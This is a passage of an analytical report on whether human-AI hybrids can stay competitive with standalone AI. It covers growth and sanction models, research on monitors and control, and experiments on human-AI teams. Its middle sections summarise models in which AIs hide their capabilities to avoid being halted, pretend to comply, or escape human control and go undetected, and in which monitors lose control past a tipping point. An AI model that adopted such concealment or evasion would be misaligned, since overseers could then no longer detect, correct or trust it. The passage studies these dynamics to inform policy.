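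The extended-mind argument does not rule this out. Clark and Chalmers argue that beliefs can extend into the world, but they allow that experiences may depend only on what happens inside the head, and they don't suggest that Otto's notebook is conscious. A person could therefore move one skill after another into modules, still have a mind by their standards at every step, and finish with beliefs and plans but no experiences. Some machine modules might be conscious, and Bostrom's fear would not apply to those. But if the modules are not conscious, McConaghy's 90-year-old discards the only part that was.

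### Three claims in one slogan

"It's all still you" runs together three claims that are easier to assess separately:

1. The merged being is the same person as before.
2. Its values are still human.
3. No unmerged AI exists anywhere else.

People's values can change a great deal over a lifetime without their becoming someone else. A person could also become someone else and keep the same values. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that a population of uploads working to protect humanity from AI would be useful even if they were different individuals from the originals.

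Only the third claim matters for competition, and it can be false even if the other two are true. Suppose a woman called Ana merges with a copy of a commercial AI model. Her friends still recognise her, she remembers her childhood, and she cares about the same things. The company that made the model still runs it in a data centre for customers who want the work done without a human. Ana's merger doesn't change those machines, and if they work faster without her, she can still lose business to them.

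Even if everyone merged, making the third claim true would still take an enforcement regime. De Garis calls the hope that merging would prevent the war he predicts naive, because it would work only if all of humanity converted at the same rate. He is worried about the people left behind. But even if everyone converted on the same day, standalone AI would still be running in data centres.

Jim Rutt, who interviewed McConaghy for the podcast, raised much the same objection that Wiblin put to Buterin, warning that the plan might control a weaker system while leaving a far more powerful one uncontrolled. McConaghy acknowledged that hybrids might lose the race. He hoped they would start with more resources, since people control almost everything today, though he expected AIs to acquire resources over time. Earlier in the interview he had rejected slowing AI down because a single defector could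 dominate everyone who complied, but a single developer who keeps running unmerged AI poses the same threat to his own plan.

Even in a world without pure AI, the first two claims might not stay true. Sotala and Valpola expect rapid selection among uploads, because employers could copy the best worker instead of hiring the second best. An upload who was a tenth of a percent better at a job, and willing to be copied without limit, might end up doing all the work in a profession. Uploads who didn't mind losing their separate identities could also spread, if merging with other minds made them more productive. Eventually, few of the survivors might be the same people as before in any sense the originals would have cared about.

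### A ban with nothing to ban

Suppose, though, that the line between hybrid and pure AI does vanish. If a person's machinery is that person, then the silicon that outlives McConaghy's 90-year-old is a human mind, and so is every copy of it. A firm accused of running pure AI could then argue that its system is a person. If a court instead ruled that a hybrid whose brain does 0.1% of the processing is pure AI, the law would ban the hybrids it is meant to protect.

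Penalties would also become harder to justify. Clark and Chalmers suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. If the AI police switched off a suspect's servers, they might injure the suspect, or kill someone who by then existed mostly on those servers. A court would want strong proof that the suspect was pure AI before allowing that, and it could not rely on the suspect's word if a pure AI would also claim to be human.

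Even a complete merger of people with machines would leave some clear cases of pure AI, such as a system in a data centre that had never been connected to anyone. But its owner would have a strong reason to connect it to someone, however loosely, and claim the protection given to hybrids. To prevent this, lawmakers would need a difference between hybrids and pure AI that remains after the merger, such as whether the human part affects what the system does. Without one, a rule against pure AI would have nothing to apply to. Regulators would also need a way to measure that difference.

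## Formal models: when pure AI spreads and what sanctions must do

Even if regulators could measure the human contribution to a hybrid, they would still need to know how much it handicaps the hybrid in competition with standalone AI. Light penalties might be enough to keep hybrids dominant if a person slows the work only slightly, but if the handicap is large, the AI police would have to find and punish defectors fast enough to offset it. Nobody has measured this handicap across a whole economy, but simple models show what it depends on.

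### The cost of waiting for a person

Suppose a project takes 1,000 hours when people do all of it. In a hybrid, a person still does 5% of the work at human speed, and the AI does the rest 100 times faster. The person takes 50 hours and the AI takes 9.5, so the hybrid finishes in 59.5 hours, about 17 times faster than people alone. Pure AI finishes in 10 hours, 100 times faster than people alone. The person's part takes up 84% of the hybrid's time. To come within 10% of pure AI's speed, the hybrid would have to cut that part from 50 hours to just over one.

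*Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), which applies Amdahl's law to hardware design, warns that real work isn't strictly sequential. A person can review one job while the AI does the next, which makes the handicap partly financial. In the example above, five reviewers working in parallel could approve as many projects a year as pure AI completes, but each project would still take longer and the firm would pay five salaries. The delay matters most in trading or combat, while the salaries would matter more to a firm that writes annual reports.

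Taking on bigger projects may not help. In *The Novelty Bottleneck*, Liang (2026) divides a task into many small decisions and assumes the AI can't guess what the person wants in a fixed fraction of them. The person has to settle those decisions, check the AI's work and correct its mistakes, so a task twice as large takes twice as much human effort. In Liang's simulations, a more capable AI cut the human effort per decision by more than half, but total effort still grew in proportion to the task's size. Liang acknowledges that this result follows largely from the assumptions. It could fail if an AI learned the person's wishes as it worked.

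A person is necessary in Liang's model because the AI works for that person and has to find out what they want. The model leaves out AI that pursues its own goals. A competitor interested only in profit could let its AI choose any product that sells and skip most of the questions.

The handicap also changes as AI improves. An AI that gets each step right 99% of the time has only a 37% chance of completing 100 steps without an error. By Liang's formula, a person who wants at least an 80% chance that each stretch is free of errors must check every 22 steps. If the AI gets 99.9% of steps right, the person can check every 223 steps. The hybrid loses much less time to checking, but the person also catches far fewer mistakes, so there is less reason to keep the person.

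### A simple model of selection and sanctions

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) describes a future in which companies drop their checks on an AI after months or years without a correction. A small growth model with invented values illustrates how fast competition could then drive people out.

Let *D* be the yearly growth rate of pure AI's resources minus that of hybrids' resources. Suppose the AI police catch the average defector *d* times a year and take a fraction *s* of its resources each time. After *t* years, the ratio of pure AI to hybrids is its starting value multiplied by

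e<sup>(*D* − *d* × *s*)*t*</sup>

Hybrids therefore keep their position only if *d* × *s* is greater than *D*. Without sanctions, the ratio grows by about 65% a year at *D* = 0.5 and more than sevenfold a year at *D* = 2. The table shows how long pure AI would take to grow from 0.1% to half of the total, and how quickly the police would have to catch the average defector to prevent that growth.

| Growth advantage *D* | Time from 0.1% to half without sanctions | Slowest workable average catch if police take everything | Slowest workable average catch if police take half |
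|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69 years | 10 years | 5 years |
| 0.5 | 14 years | 2 years | 1 year |
| 2 | 3.5 years | 6 months | 3 months |
| 5 | 1.4 years | 10 weeks | 5 weeks |

Harsher sanctions can make up for slow detection only until the police take everything a defector has. After that, only faster detection helps. Enforcement too weak to stop pure AI still slows its spread. For example, at *D* = 0.5, sanctions that take 0.4 a year from pure AI delay the halfway point from 14 years to 69.

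Wrongly penalising hybrids makes the condition harder to meet. If the police do this to the average hybrid *e* times a year, hybrids keep their position only if *s* × (*d* − *e*) is greater than *D*. A subsidy that raised hybrids' growth rate by 0.1 a year would help hybrids as much as sanctions that lowered pure AI's growth rate by the same amount.

The main unknown is *D*. It can't be inferred from the speeds in the project example, because a firm that works six times faster doesn't grow six times faster if it runs short of customers, chips or electricity. *D* would be negative if people improved the results by more than they cost. It would also differ between industries and change over time, but the model holds it constant. The model also tracks shares rather than totals, so hybrids could become richer every year and still end up with a tiny part of the economy.

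The police in this model only shrink defectors that already exist, but sanctions may also persuade people not to defect. Older models of teams racing to develop AI cover this case. In *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020), two teams divide a fixed market in proportion to their speed, and a team that takes safety precautions pays for them and moves more slowly. *To regulate or not* (2019) includes a chance that a careless team is caught and earns nothing in that round.

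These models fit hybrids fairly well if the precaution is keeping a person in the process. Suppose the person costs a tenth of the market's value, and both teams keep one. Each earns half the market minus that tenth, or 40%. A team that drops its person and becomes six times faster, roughly the gap in the project example, takes 86% of the market. If it looks only one round ahead, it will keep the person when dropping them brings more than about a 53% chance of losing that round's income. Even if dropping the person made the team infinitely faster, a 60% chance would be enough to deter it, because the market is fixed and no team can win more than all of it. But in the growth model, the required rate of detection rises without limit as pure AI's advantage grows. Which model is more realistic depends on whether pure AI can reinvest what it wins.

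The race models also include a large prize for the team that finishes first. If the prize is big enough, a better chance of winning it is worth losing one round's income, and only a sanction that made the prize impossible to win would deter teams.

### What gives people bargaining power

Two papers from November 2026 study in more depth how AI that serves people could survive competition. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) and *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) both compare aligned AI, which gives up something for people's benefit, with misaligned AI, which doesn't. Neither models competition between hybrids and pure AI. A hybrid can pursue terrible ends and a pure AI could be kind, so the results apply to hybrids only where the reasoning depends on the disadvantage of involving people and not on the AI's goals.

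Mohseni examines the hope that people and AI will stay on good terms because each needs the other. In the model, people and AI divide a fixed stock of resources. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if cooperation broke down. For people, that may be less than they had before AI, because an AI that outbids them for land and energy leaves them poorer even without a fight. So people could have good reason to accept a peaceful deal that leaves them worse off than if nobody had built AI.

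People have leverage if the AI depends on what they supply, or if they can penalize it when cooperation fails. Let θ be the fraction of its full output that the AI could produce without people. An AI that cares nothing for people will give up at most 1 − θ of the resources to keep their help, since beyond that it does better alone. It follows, as Theorem 1 of the paper states, that a deal can leave both sides better off only if 1 − θ is larger than both the share people need to match their lives before AI and the share that keeps them able to work. In one of Mohseni's examples, AI makes resources three times as productive in human hands, so people need a third of them to live as well as before. No such deal exists once the AI can produce two thirds of its full output alone.

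This condition doesn't depend on how capable the AI is, because greater capability increases the gains from human help and from going without it in the same proportion. It does weaken people's other kind of leverage, the power to destroy the AI's output. If people can destroy a fraction γ of the AI's potential output, the most it will give up rises to 1 − θ + γ. But the same amount of damage is a smaller fraction of a larger output, so γ shrinks unless people's power to do damage grows as fast as that output.

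The same reasoning applies to an owner who cares only about profit and is deciding whether to unbundle a hybrid. Suppose the AI alone would earn 95% of what the hybrid earns. The owner will keep the person if the person costs less than 5% of the hybrid's earnings. If the person costs 20%, the owner will keep them only if unbundling carries an expected penalty of more than 15%. In Mohseni's model θ can't exceed 1, so at worst people add nothing. But if a person slows the AI down, as in the project example, the owner would earn more without them even if they worked for free, and only a sanction or the owner's goodwill would keep them there.

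When the condition in Theorem 1 holds, people can get a good deal, but they aren't guaranteed one. Mohseni solved the model for 16,384 combinations of values. The condition held in 62% of them, but people came out ahead of an uncaring AI in only 37%, because in the other cases where it held, the AI had enough bargaining power to keep most of the gains. These percentages reflect the ranges of values Mohseni chose and aren't probabilities.

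Another result is that if the AI can get the same help from any of several similar groups, the groups undercut one another until each gets only what it would have had without a deal. The same would be true of people in hybrids. Even if every AI needed a human partner, it wouldn't need any particular one, so wages could be very low. People could avoid this by bargaining together, as a union does.

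### When misaligned AIs spread

Mohseni's Theorem 7 concerns a population of competing AIs that grow in proportion to the resources they keep. An aligned AI leaves a share *x* of its resources to people, and a misaligned one leaves nothing. Monitors detect a misaligned AI with probability *q* and remove a fraction σ of its resources. On average, the misaligned AI keeps a share 1 − σ*q* and the aligned one keeps 1 − *x*, so misaligned AIs spread whenever σ*q* is less than *x*. If aligned AIs leave a third to people and a sanction removes half of a misaligned AI's resources, monitors must keep detecting more than two thirds of misaligned AIs for alignment to persist.

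This is the same inequality as in the simple model, with the share left to people in place of *D*. It applies to hybrids if keeping a person lowers growth by a steady amount and sanctions take a steady fraction of a defector's resources. A benevolent pure AI that spends nothing on human partners and gives its profits to charity would have the same advantage over hybrids as one that keeps its savings, as long as it reinvests enough to grow faster than they do.

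Theorem 7 also covers monitors who come from the AI population itself. As misaligned AIs become more common, more of the monitors are misaligned and detection falls, which creates a tipping point. If monitors detect 90% of misaligned AIs when there are hardly any, and the other numbers stay the same, the tipping point is 26% of the population. Misaligned AIs die out below that share and take over above it.

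An enforcement regime that hybrids staff and pay for would probably have a tipping point too, because its strength would depend on theirs. Suppose the police catch the average defector once a year when pure AI is very rare, confiscate everything it has, and have a detection rate proportional to the hybrids' share of the total. They would then lose control once pure AI passed 50% of the total if *D* = 0.5, or 20% if *D* = 0.8. A regime could look successful for years and then fail after one bad period, such as a war in which several states ran pure AI at once.

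Detection may also get harder as AI improves. Mohseni analyses a situation in which people would halt a highly capable AI if they knew what it could do. When such AIs are fairly rare and hiding takes little effort, all of them, including the aligned ones, do better by appearing less capable. A ban on pure AI would give its owners a similar incentive. Someone running a harmless system would have as much reason to hide it as someone planning a coup, so the police couldn't treat secrecy as evidence of bad intentions.

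Mohseni recommends drawing monitors from outside the population they monitor. For a ban on pure AI, the most independent monitors would be people who don't rely on AI, but they would be slow and might understand little of what they were inspecting. The paper also assumes, without proving, that AI will come to need people less and that people's power to punish it will fall behind. If either assumption is wrong, people could keep their leverage much longer.

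### Alignment as insurance

Lo and Zhao start instead from the observation that AIs built on the same technology can all fail together. They model "lineages", groups of AIs that share weights and infrastructure. An aligned AI spends a fraction *c* of its resources on services to people, while a self-directed one spends everything on copying itself. In each cycle of training and deployment, with probability *p*, a shock such as a flaw in shared software disables a whole lineage. People then restore some of the AIs, preferring those that helped them.

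A purely self-directed lineage grows fastest in normal times. But if AIs can't repair themselves and people restore only aligned ones, the first shock wipes that lineage out, however much it has grown. A lineage with some aligned members survives, so in the long run natural selection favours a mixture, in which alignment works as insurance. Under these conditions, the favoured share of aligned behaviour is *p*/*c*, capped at 100%, where *p* is the chance of a shock and *c* is the cost of alignment. If *p* is 2% and *c* is 10%, the share is 20%.

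This insurance loses its value if people target their help too inaccurately or if AIs become too good at repairing themselves. With the same numbers, selection favours any alignment only if people restore aligned AIs more than about 86% of the time and self-directed ones less than about 14%. Once AIs can restore about a fifth as many copies as people can, alignment disappears even if people never make a mistake. Alignment can also disappear without any improvement in technology if the number of AIs grows while the amount of human help stays fixed, because each AI then gets less help.

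The mechanism could protect hybrids if governments controlled recovery from disasters and favoured systems with people in them. After a major cyberattack, for example, they might reconnect hybrids first. Owners would then have a reason to keep people who were a burden in ordinary times. This assumes that pure AI couldn't restart without official help, which is less likely to be true if it has copies in many countries. Even then, this insurance might only guarantee that some hybrids survive. A company could run mostly pure AI and keep a few hybrids for emergencies, much as the favoured mixture in the example is only 20% aligned.

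### Why people might stop monitoring

Finding out which AIs deserve help takes effort, and people who make no effort can share the benefits. Lo and Zhao model two types of people, those who target their help and those who help indiscriminately, and assume that the type with more descendants spreads. If both types benefit equally from aligned AI, the careful type dies out because only its members put effort into monitoring. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, monitoring can survive, but only if enough people already do it. A few people monitoring alone don't change how AIs behave, so they get nothing back for their effort.

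Inheritance over human generations poorly describes monitoring by governments, which can tax everyone to pay for it. But governments can free-ride on each other without generations passing. A state that inspects its data centres pays the inspectors and may lose business to states that don't. If inspections hold back pure AI, every state where hybrids compete gains, including those that inspected nothing. The result also applies to governments if they can't exclude free-riders from this benefit. A treaty could change this by giving only its members something valuable, such as access to advanced chips.

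Lo and Zhao also consider whether people will remain able to punish AI. Relying on AI is more productive until the AI fails, while keeping independent skills is a constant burden. They find that as failures become rarer, selection leaves fewer people with independent skills, which weakens the penalties people can impose. More reliable AI could therefore mean fewer of the outside monitors that Mohseni recommends. Governments could counter this by paying some people to keep their skills, as they pay soldiers in peacetime.

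### When harsher penalties backfire

The growth model suggests that a heavier penalty is always better for hybrids if the police make no mistakes. Lo and Zhao show how mistakes and cheating change this. In their model of human control, evaluators try to penalise self-directed AI, and an AI lineage can ignore the rules, comply, pretend to comply, or escape to places that people don't control. Complying reduces growth by 10%, pretending by 15%, and escaping by 20%. Evaluators misclassify 10% of AIs that comply and 10% of those that openly ignore the rules. They never catch those that pretend or escape.

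If the penalty removes less than about 12% of a penalised AI's growth, AIs that ignore the rules grow fastest. Compliant AIs grow fastest when the penalty is between 12% and 56%, and pretenders do when it is higher. A harsher penalty slows compliant lineages more than pretenders because compliant AIs are sometimes penalised by mistake, while successful pretenders never are. At a penalty of 90%, a compliant lineage grows at 82% of the maximum rate and a pretender at 85%.

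This result applies to hybrids with little change. Complying means keeping a person who really affects the work, and pretending means paying someone to approve whatever the AI proposes. Pretending would probably cost less, because a person who clicks "approve" without reading causes much less delay than one who thinks about each decision. In Lo and Zhao's formula, if pretending costs less, no penalty of any size makes compliance the best choice. Regulators would first have to make pretending expensive or easy to catch.

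The model assumes that pretenders never get caught, which is an exaggeration. If evaluators penalised pretenders more often than compliant lineages, a harsher penalty could again help compliance. The practical advice is to reduce false accusations and expose pretenders before raising fines.

### What happens when enforcement ends

Lo and Zhao find that even if control works and nearly every AI is aligned when it ends, selection then favours whichever behaviour grows fastest under the new conditions. If people help aligned and misaligned AIs equally, alignment only slows an AI's growth. If fully aligned AIs lose 5% per cycle relative to self-directed ones, and there are few shocks, they fall to about 8% of their former relative size in one human generation of 50 cycles. Any lineages that had only pretended to be aligned would make the decline look faster than it was.

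Suppressing pure AI for a long time doesn't by itself make it less competitive. If *D* is still positive when sanctions stop, pure AI starts growing again from whatever share is left. At *D* = 0.5, it takes about 14 years to grow from one part in a thousand to half, and about 28 years from one part in a million, so a thousandfold reduction in the starting share only doubles the time. Lo and Zhao derive a minimum time for one type of AI to overtake another, and it has the same form: the logarithm of the initial disadvantage, divided by the growth advantage.

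The result assumes that some pure AI survives or that someone can rebuild it. Deleting every copy wouldn't be enough if people still knew how to make one. Enforcement can therefore end safely only if something else has removed pure AI's advantage or people no longer mind losing to it. This condition matters when choosing between a bridge regime and a permanent one.

Lo and Zhao tested how often selection favours enough alignment for people to survive, using 400,000 combinations of values in each of several scenarios. When people only restored AIs after shocks, selection favoured enough alignment in 2.4% of combinations. When people also gave approved AIs a reward worth 20% of their normal growth, the share rose to 36%. With more frequent shocks, better targeting, less burdensome alignment and a lower level of alignment needed for survival, it reached 99.7% even without rewards. Lo and Zhao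 warn against reading these figures as probabilities, since nobody knows the true values. But the results show that rewards can matter a great deal, which suggests that subsidies for real human contribution deserve as much attention as penalties for leaving people out.

### If people keep finding new work

All of this is less worrying if AI continues to need people. One way this could happen, according to Mohseni, is that new tasks for humans keep appearing. The idea comes from Acemoglu and Restrepo's *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018), which models an economy where machines take over old tasks while people create new ones. Automation makes human labour cheaper, which reduces the incentive to automate further and encourages the creation of tasks for people. The economy can then grow steadily without automating everything. But if capital is cheap enough relative to wages in the long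 run, machines end up doing all the tasks.

If new tasks appear fast enough, θ never reaches 1 in Mohseni's model, and *D* might stay at or below zero in the simple one. Hybrids would then keep their position without enforcement, but only if AI can't soon learn the new tasks. Restrepo, who helped develop the theory of new tasks, has since modelled an economy in which AI can do all economically valuable work. In that model, presented in *We Won't be Missed* (2025), machines take over every task essential to growth, and labour's share of national income falls towards zero. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) notes that total wages in the model are at least as high as before, so people could lose their position without becoming poorer.

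*Some Simple Economics of AGI* argues that adding more AI labour without enough human oversight produces work that looks useful but does hidden damage. Pure AI's advantage would then be smaller than it appears. This protects hybrids only if the firms that cause the damage bear it. If it falls on customers or the public, those firms keep growing until someone makes them pay for it.

*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) shows that human labour persists, even with unlimited computing power, if at least one essential physical task is impossible to automate. The need for that labour would give people leverage over AI, but it wouldn't necessarily preserve hybrids. An AI could hire electricians to maintain its data centre and still make all its own decisions.

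Human judgment could keep hybrids dominant only if it remained valuable in the industries where growth brings power. A pure AI that outperformed hybrids only at trading could use its profits to buy its way into everything else.

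## Experiments, contests and workplaces: do people still add anything to AI?

Researchers have tested what human judgment still adds to AI on many tasks. The most informative studies score the AI alone, the person alone and the two together. If the pair scores higher than the AI alone, unbundling them reduces performance. Otherwise, the person adds expense without improving the score, and may lower it.

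### Freestyle chess

Chess has the longest record of people and computers playing as a team. In 1998 the world champion Garry Kasparov played Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, with each allowed to consult a computer during the game. The match ended 3–3, although Kasparov had beaten Topalov 4–0 without computers a month earlier. Kasparov blamed the computers for cancelling his advantage in calculating tactics.

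In 2005 the website Playchess held a "freestyle" tournament open to any mixture of people and programs. Kasparov wrote in his 2010 essay *The Chess Master and the Computer* that teams of people and machines outplayed even the strongest computers, including Hydra, a machine built only for chess. Two American amateurs, Steven Cramton and Zackary Stephen, won with three ordinary computers, ahead of teams that included grandmasters. Kasparov credited their skill in directing the programs to the positions that most needed deeper analysis.

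Chess programs then improved until they needed little human guidance. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat Stockfish, a leading conventional program. The best programs are now rated several hundred points above the best human players. Under the standard rating formula, a player rated 750 points below an opponent is expected to score about 1.3% of the available game points.

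Correspondence chess is still a test of human-AI teams, because players have days for each move and the international federation lets them use programs. The great majority of games in recent world championship finals have ended in draws. One possible explanation is that people no longer add anything. Another is that chess is a draw when both sides play well enough, in which case even a useful human contribution would rarely change a result. Teams had a clear advantage in 2005, and by the early 2020s the results no longer showed one, though no single match marks the change.

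Unlike a chess player, who can't do better than a win, a company can keep earning slightly more by making slightly better decisions than its rival.

### When a weaker partner helps

Cramton and Stephen would have lost to their own computers, yet they improved the team. A weaker partner can help by making different mistakes.

Suppose an AI and a person each estimate a number, such as next year's sales, and neither tends to be too high or too low. Call the AI's typical error *a*, the person's typical error *h*, and the correlation between their errors ρ. The best weighted average of the two estimates gives the person some weight only if

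ρ < *a*/*h*

If the person's errors are twice as large as the AI's, the person can help only when the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. If the correlation is zero, whether the person helps depends on how much weight their estimate gets. Giving it a fifth of the weight makes the typical error about 11% smaller than the AI's alone, while weighting the two estimates equally makes it about 12% larger.

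People seem to be bad at choosing that weight. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, combined 106 experiments. On average, the human-AI pairs did 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever member did better alone, but 0.64 better than the person alone.

When people alone outperformed the AI, adding the AI produced a gain of 0.46, but when the AI alone was better, adding the person produced a loss of 0.54. Pairs also did worse than the stronger partner at making decisions, such as spotting fake reviews. They did slightly better than the stronger partner at creating things, such as text or images, but this gain was too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and only about a tenth of the results concerned such work.

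The experiments were published between 2020 and mid-2023, so most of them used much weaker AI than today's. If the pattern has held, newer models make things worse for hybrids, because each improvement makes the AI the stronger partner on more tasks. But the average covers many ways of working together, including some poor ones. In many of the experiments, the AI made a recommendation and the person accepted or rejected it, so the person had full control over how much weight to give the recommendation but little help in deciding.

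### Medicine

Three medical experiments fit this pattern, although their models are now old. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors written cases to diagnose. Doctors who could use GPT-4 scored 76%, barely more than the 74% scored by those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the conventional group.

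*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett et al., 2025) tested a more structured arrangement in a trial with 70 clinicians. The clinician and the AI each made a diagnosis independently, and the AI then summarized where they agreed and differed. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave their own first, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The AI alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from either result. With this procedure, clinicians gained most of the benefit from AI that doctors in the earlier study had missed, but they still didn't outperform the AI alone.

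The third experiment, *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions* (Bean et al., 2025), put 1,298 members of the public in the patient's role and asked them to work out what was wrong in a medical scenario and where to seek care. Chatbots given the full scenario named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same chatbots named one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people without them. Chatbot users often left out important symptoms or failed to pick the right answer from the chatbot's suggestions.

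This last result is weaker evidence against hybrids than it looks, because the chatbots working alone read a complete written description, which no real patient supplies. In ordinary medicine, somebody has to report the pain and usually examine the patient. A person may be a poor source of this information and still be the only one, at least until sensors or robots can collect it.

### Forecasting

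Forecasting gives people a fairer test, because nobody knows the answers when the contest begins. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares teams of ten professional forecasters and the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 0.26 points per question from May to August 2026. A gap at least that large would arise by chance 93.5% of the time, so the teams were effectively tied.

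The bots had caught up quickly. They trailed by 20 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Individual professionals still did better than individual bots this summer. The four highest scorers were all human, and people took six of the top ten places, down from nine in spring.

Other contests have had similar results. In July, the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI agents had probably matched skilled forecasters on its ForecastBench test (de Neufville, 2026, *Tetlock Among the Machines*). On 20 August, a bot was leading the summer Metaculus Cup, which is open to both people and machines. De Neufville had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best forecasters, but he has now changed his mind. He works with a company that makes AI forecasters.

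None of these contests measures a hybrid, since each forecast counts for one side or the other. But combining the two should help most when they tie. If the teams are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of 0.8, averaging their forecasts would make the typical error about 5% smaller than with bots alone. At a correlation of 0.5, it would be 13% smaller.

The advantage would disappear if the bots pulled well ahead, unless the person's share of the vote shrank to match. Weak members can damage a team. Among Metaculus's own bots, the ten best scored 0.26 points below the professionals, while a team of all 274 scored 12.08 below. In 2028, a human forecaster might be as far behind the best AI as the 200th bot is behind the first.

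### Choosing experiments

For hybrids to stay dominant, people would have to keep adding something to AI research in particular, because whoever improves AI fastest may gain an advantage in everything else. Part of that research is deciding which experiments to run. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tests this skill separately from coding. A "Researcher", which can be a model or a person, proposes experiments and interprets the results, while a "Coder", always Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. There are eight tasks, such as choosing training data for a language model, and each attempt gets 40 hours on one H100, a common AI chip.

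Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, and used the best attempt as the standard for comparison. They estimated that a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), meaning it needed less than half as much computing time to reach the same results. An average run with Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

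The experts were already working as hybrids, because Opus 4.8 did their coding. The study therefore contains a removal test, which measures the human contribution by comparing a hybrid with the same AI running alone. When Opus 4.8 took both roles, it was 0.84 times as efficient as the experts working with it (confidence interval 0.45 to 1.78), so the best expert may have added a little to Opus 4.8, or nothing. Replacing the expert with Opus 5.5 was a clear improvement.

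The comparison puts the experts at a disadvantage in one respect, because Jaffe and Sherburn didn't let them use AI to design experiments or interpret results, though almost any researcher now would use it that way. An expert who read Opus 5.5's proposals and overruled the bad ones might have done better than either alone.

Judging by the transcripts, such an expert could help tell which improvements are real. The strongest people began by repeating the same experiment to measure how much its result varied, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another Anthropic model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake luck for progress. Models could presumably learn to measure this variation, since doing so is a standard research method and easy to describe.

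Jaffe and Sherburn also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality and found that every component had already appeared in the published literature. The same was true of the experts' submissions. This may reflect the tasks, which reward steady improvement within 40 hours, more than either side's imagination.

The tasks also come with a clear score, which real research often lacks. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four of them, the efficiency of an earlier model, Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 to 0.54 times the experts'. The drop wasn't statistically significant, and no expert attempted the harder version, so people's efficiency might have fallen as much. The study also didn't require anyone to choose which problem to work on.

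The models' advantage may grow or shrink. Since December 2025 the best models' efficiency has doubled about every three months. The quality of their final results has doubled more slowly, every 14.6 months, with no sign of speeding up. The first trend would matter to a firm limited by computing time, and the second to one that could wait for the best answer.

### Judging which ideas are worth pursuing

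People did better at judging whole research plans. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to score AI-written proposals for AI safety research. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which the researchers felt confident and scored one proposal well above the other. Most models did little better than guessing at which proposal the researchers had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the same one 60% of the time. Baig and colleagues estimate that another researcher would do so 77% of the time.

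The correct answer here is the proposal researchers preferred, and nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked. If researchers share a mistaken fashion, a model could lose points for choosing the better proposal. Baig and colleagues also discarded the pairs on which researchers were unsure, which favours people. Before discussing the proposals with one another, researchers agreed only 53% of the time. With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten points either way.

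*IdeaTaste* (2026) partly checks this by comparing more than 90,000 AI-written proposals with the papers people published in 2026. Six models wrote the proposals after reading the literature up to 2025 in four research areas. They covered a similar range of topics and methods to the human papers but rarely arrived at the same concrete approaches. Similarity to human work is again a questionable measure of quality, but experts who didn't know which proposals came from AI also rated them below the human papers, with the widest gap on expected success. Proposals with ideas that no human paper shared did worst, so the models' unusual ideas were mostly not good ideas that people had missed.

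A model can therefore be better than an expert at finding the next experiment within a project but worse at judging whether the project is worth doing. A hybrid in which people choose projects and AI runs them fits these results. It also needs people for only a small part of the working day, so by Amdahl's law people would hardly slow it down.

This division of labour depends on a gap that Baig and colleagues think future models could close. They note that Fable 5 already reached 69% on pairs of proposals that answered different questions. The gap would also matter less if experiments became so cheap that a firm could try every project and keep the ones that worked, because good judgment is worth less when failed attempts cost less.

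### Inside the AI companies

Laboratory tests hold the task fixed, while companies can change which tasks they give to AI. OpenAI has published two reports on how its own researchers use agents. The first, *Research acceleration* (September 2026), shows that agents were completing harder tasks, but that people had stepped in at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Very little of what the agents wrote was high-level planning, and people still chose the priorities.

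The second report, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* of November, counts tasks that agents finished with no help. For work that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and for work of four to eight hours it rose from 13% to 35%, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Researchers may also have learned which jobs to delegate, so better models may explain only part of the rise. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a finished model.

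At these rates, a hybrid does better than either the person or the agent alone. Suppose a job takes a person three hours and an agent succeeds at it 46% of the time. If the person spends 15 minutes checking each result and redoes every failure, the average job takes them about 1.9 hours instead of three. The agent alone would leave more than half the jobs undone.

Now suppose the agent succeeds 95% of the time. The person spends 24 minutes per job on average, 15 of them on checking. Over 100 jobs, the person works 40 hours and rescues five jobs that would have failed. A company that can tolerate one failure in 20 will stop paying for that work, but companies that need fewer failures, such as makers of aircraft software, will keep the person. The example also assumes that checking catches every failure, which becomes less likely as failures become rarer.

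OpenAI's researchers seem to place themselves between these cases. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent would hypothetically give up 40% of their team for three months' access to the best agents, The Rundown AI reports. That implies that the agents can replace much of a team but not all of it. Interviewees complained about the agents' research judgment, and when they discussed ideas behind the model GPT-6 Astra, they credited those ideas to people. But they said the coding agent Codex had helped produce some of the key insights behind its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" that people would keep their advantage in ideas.

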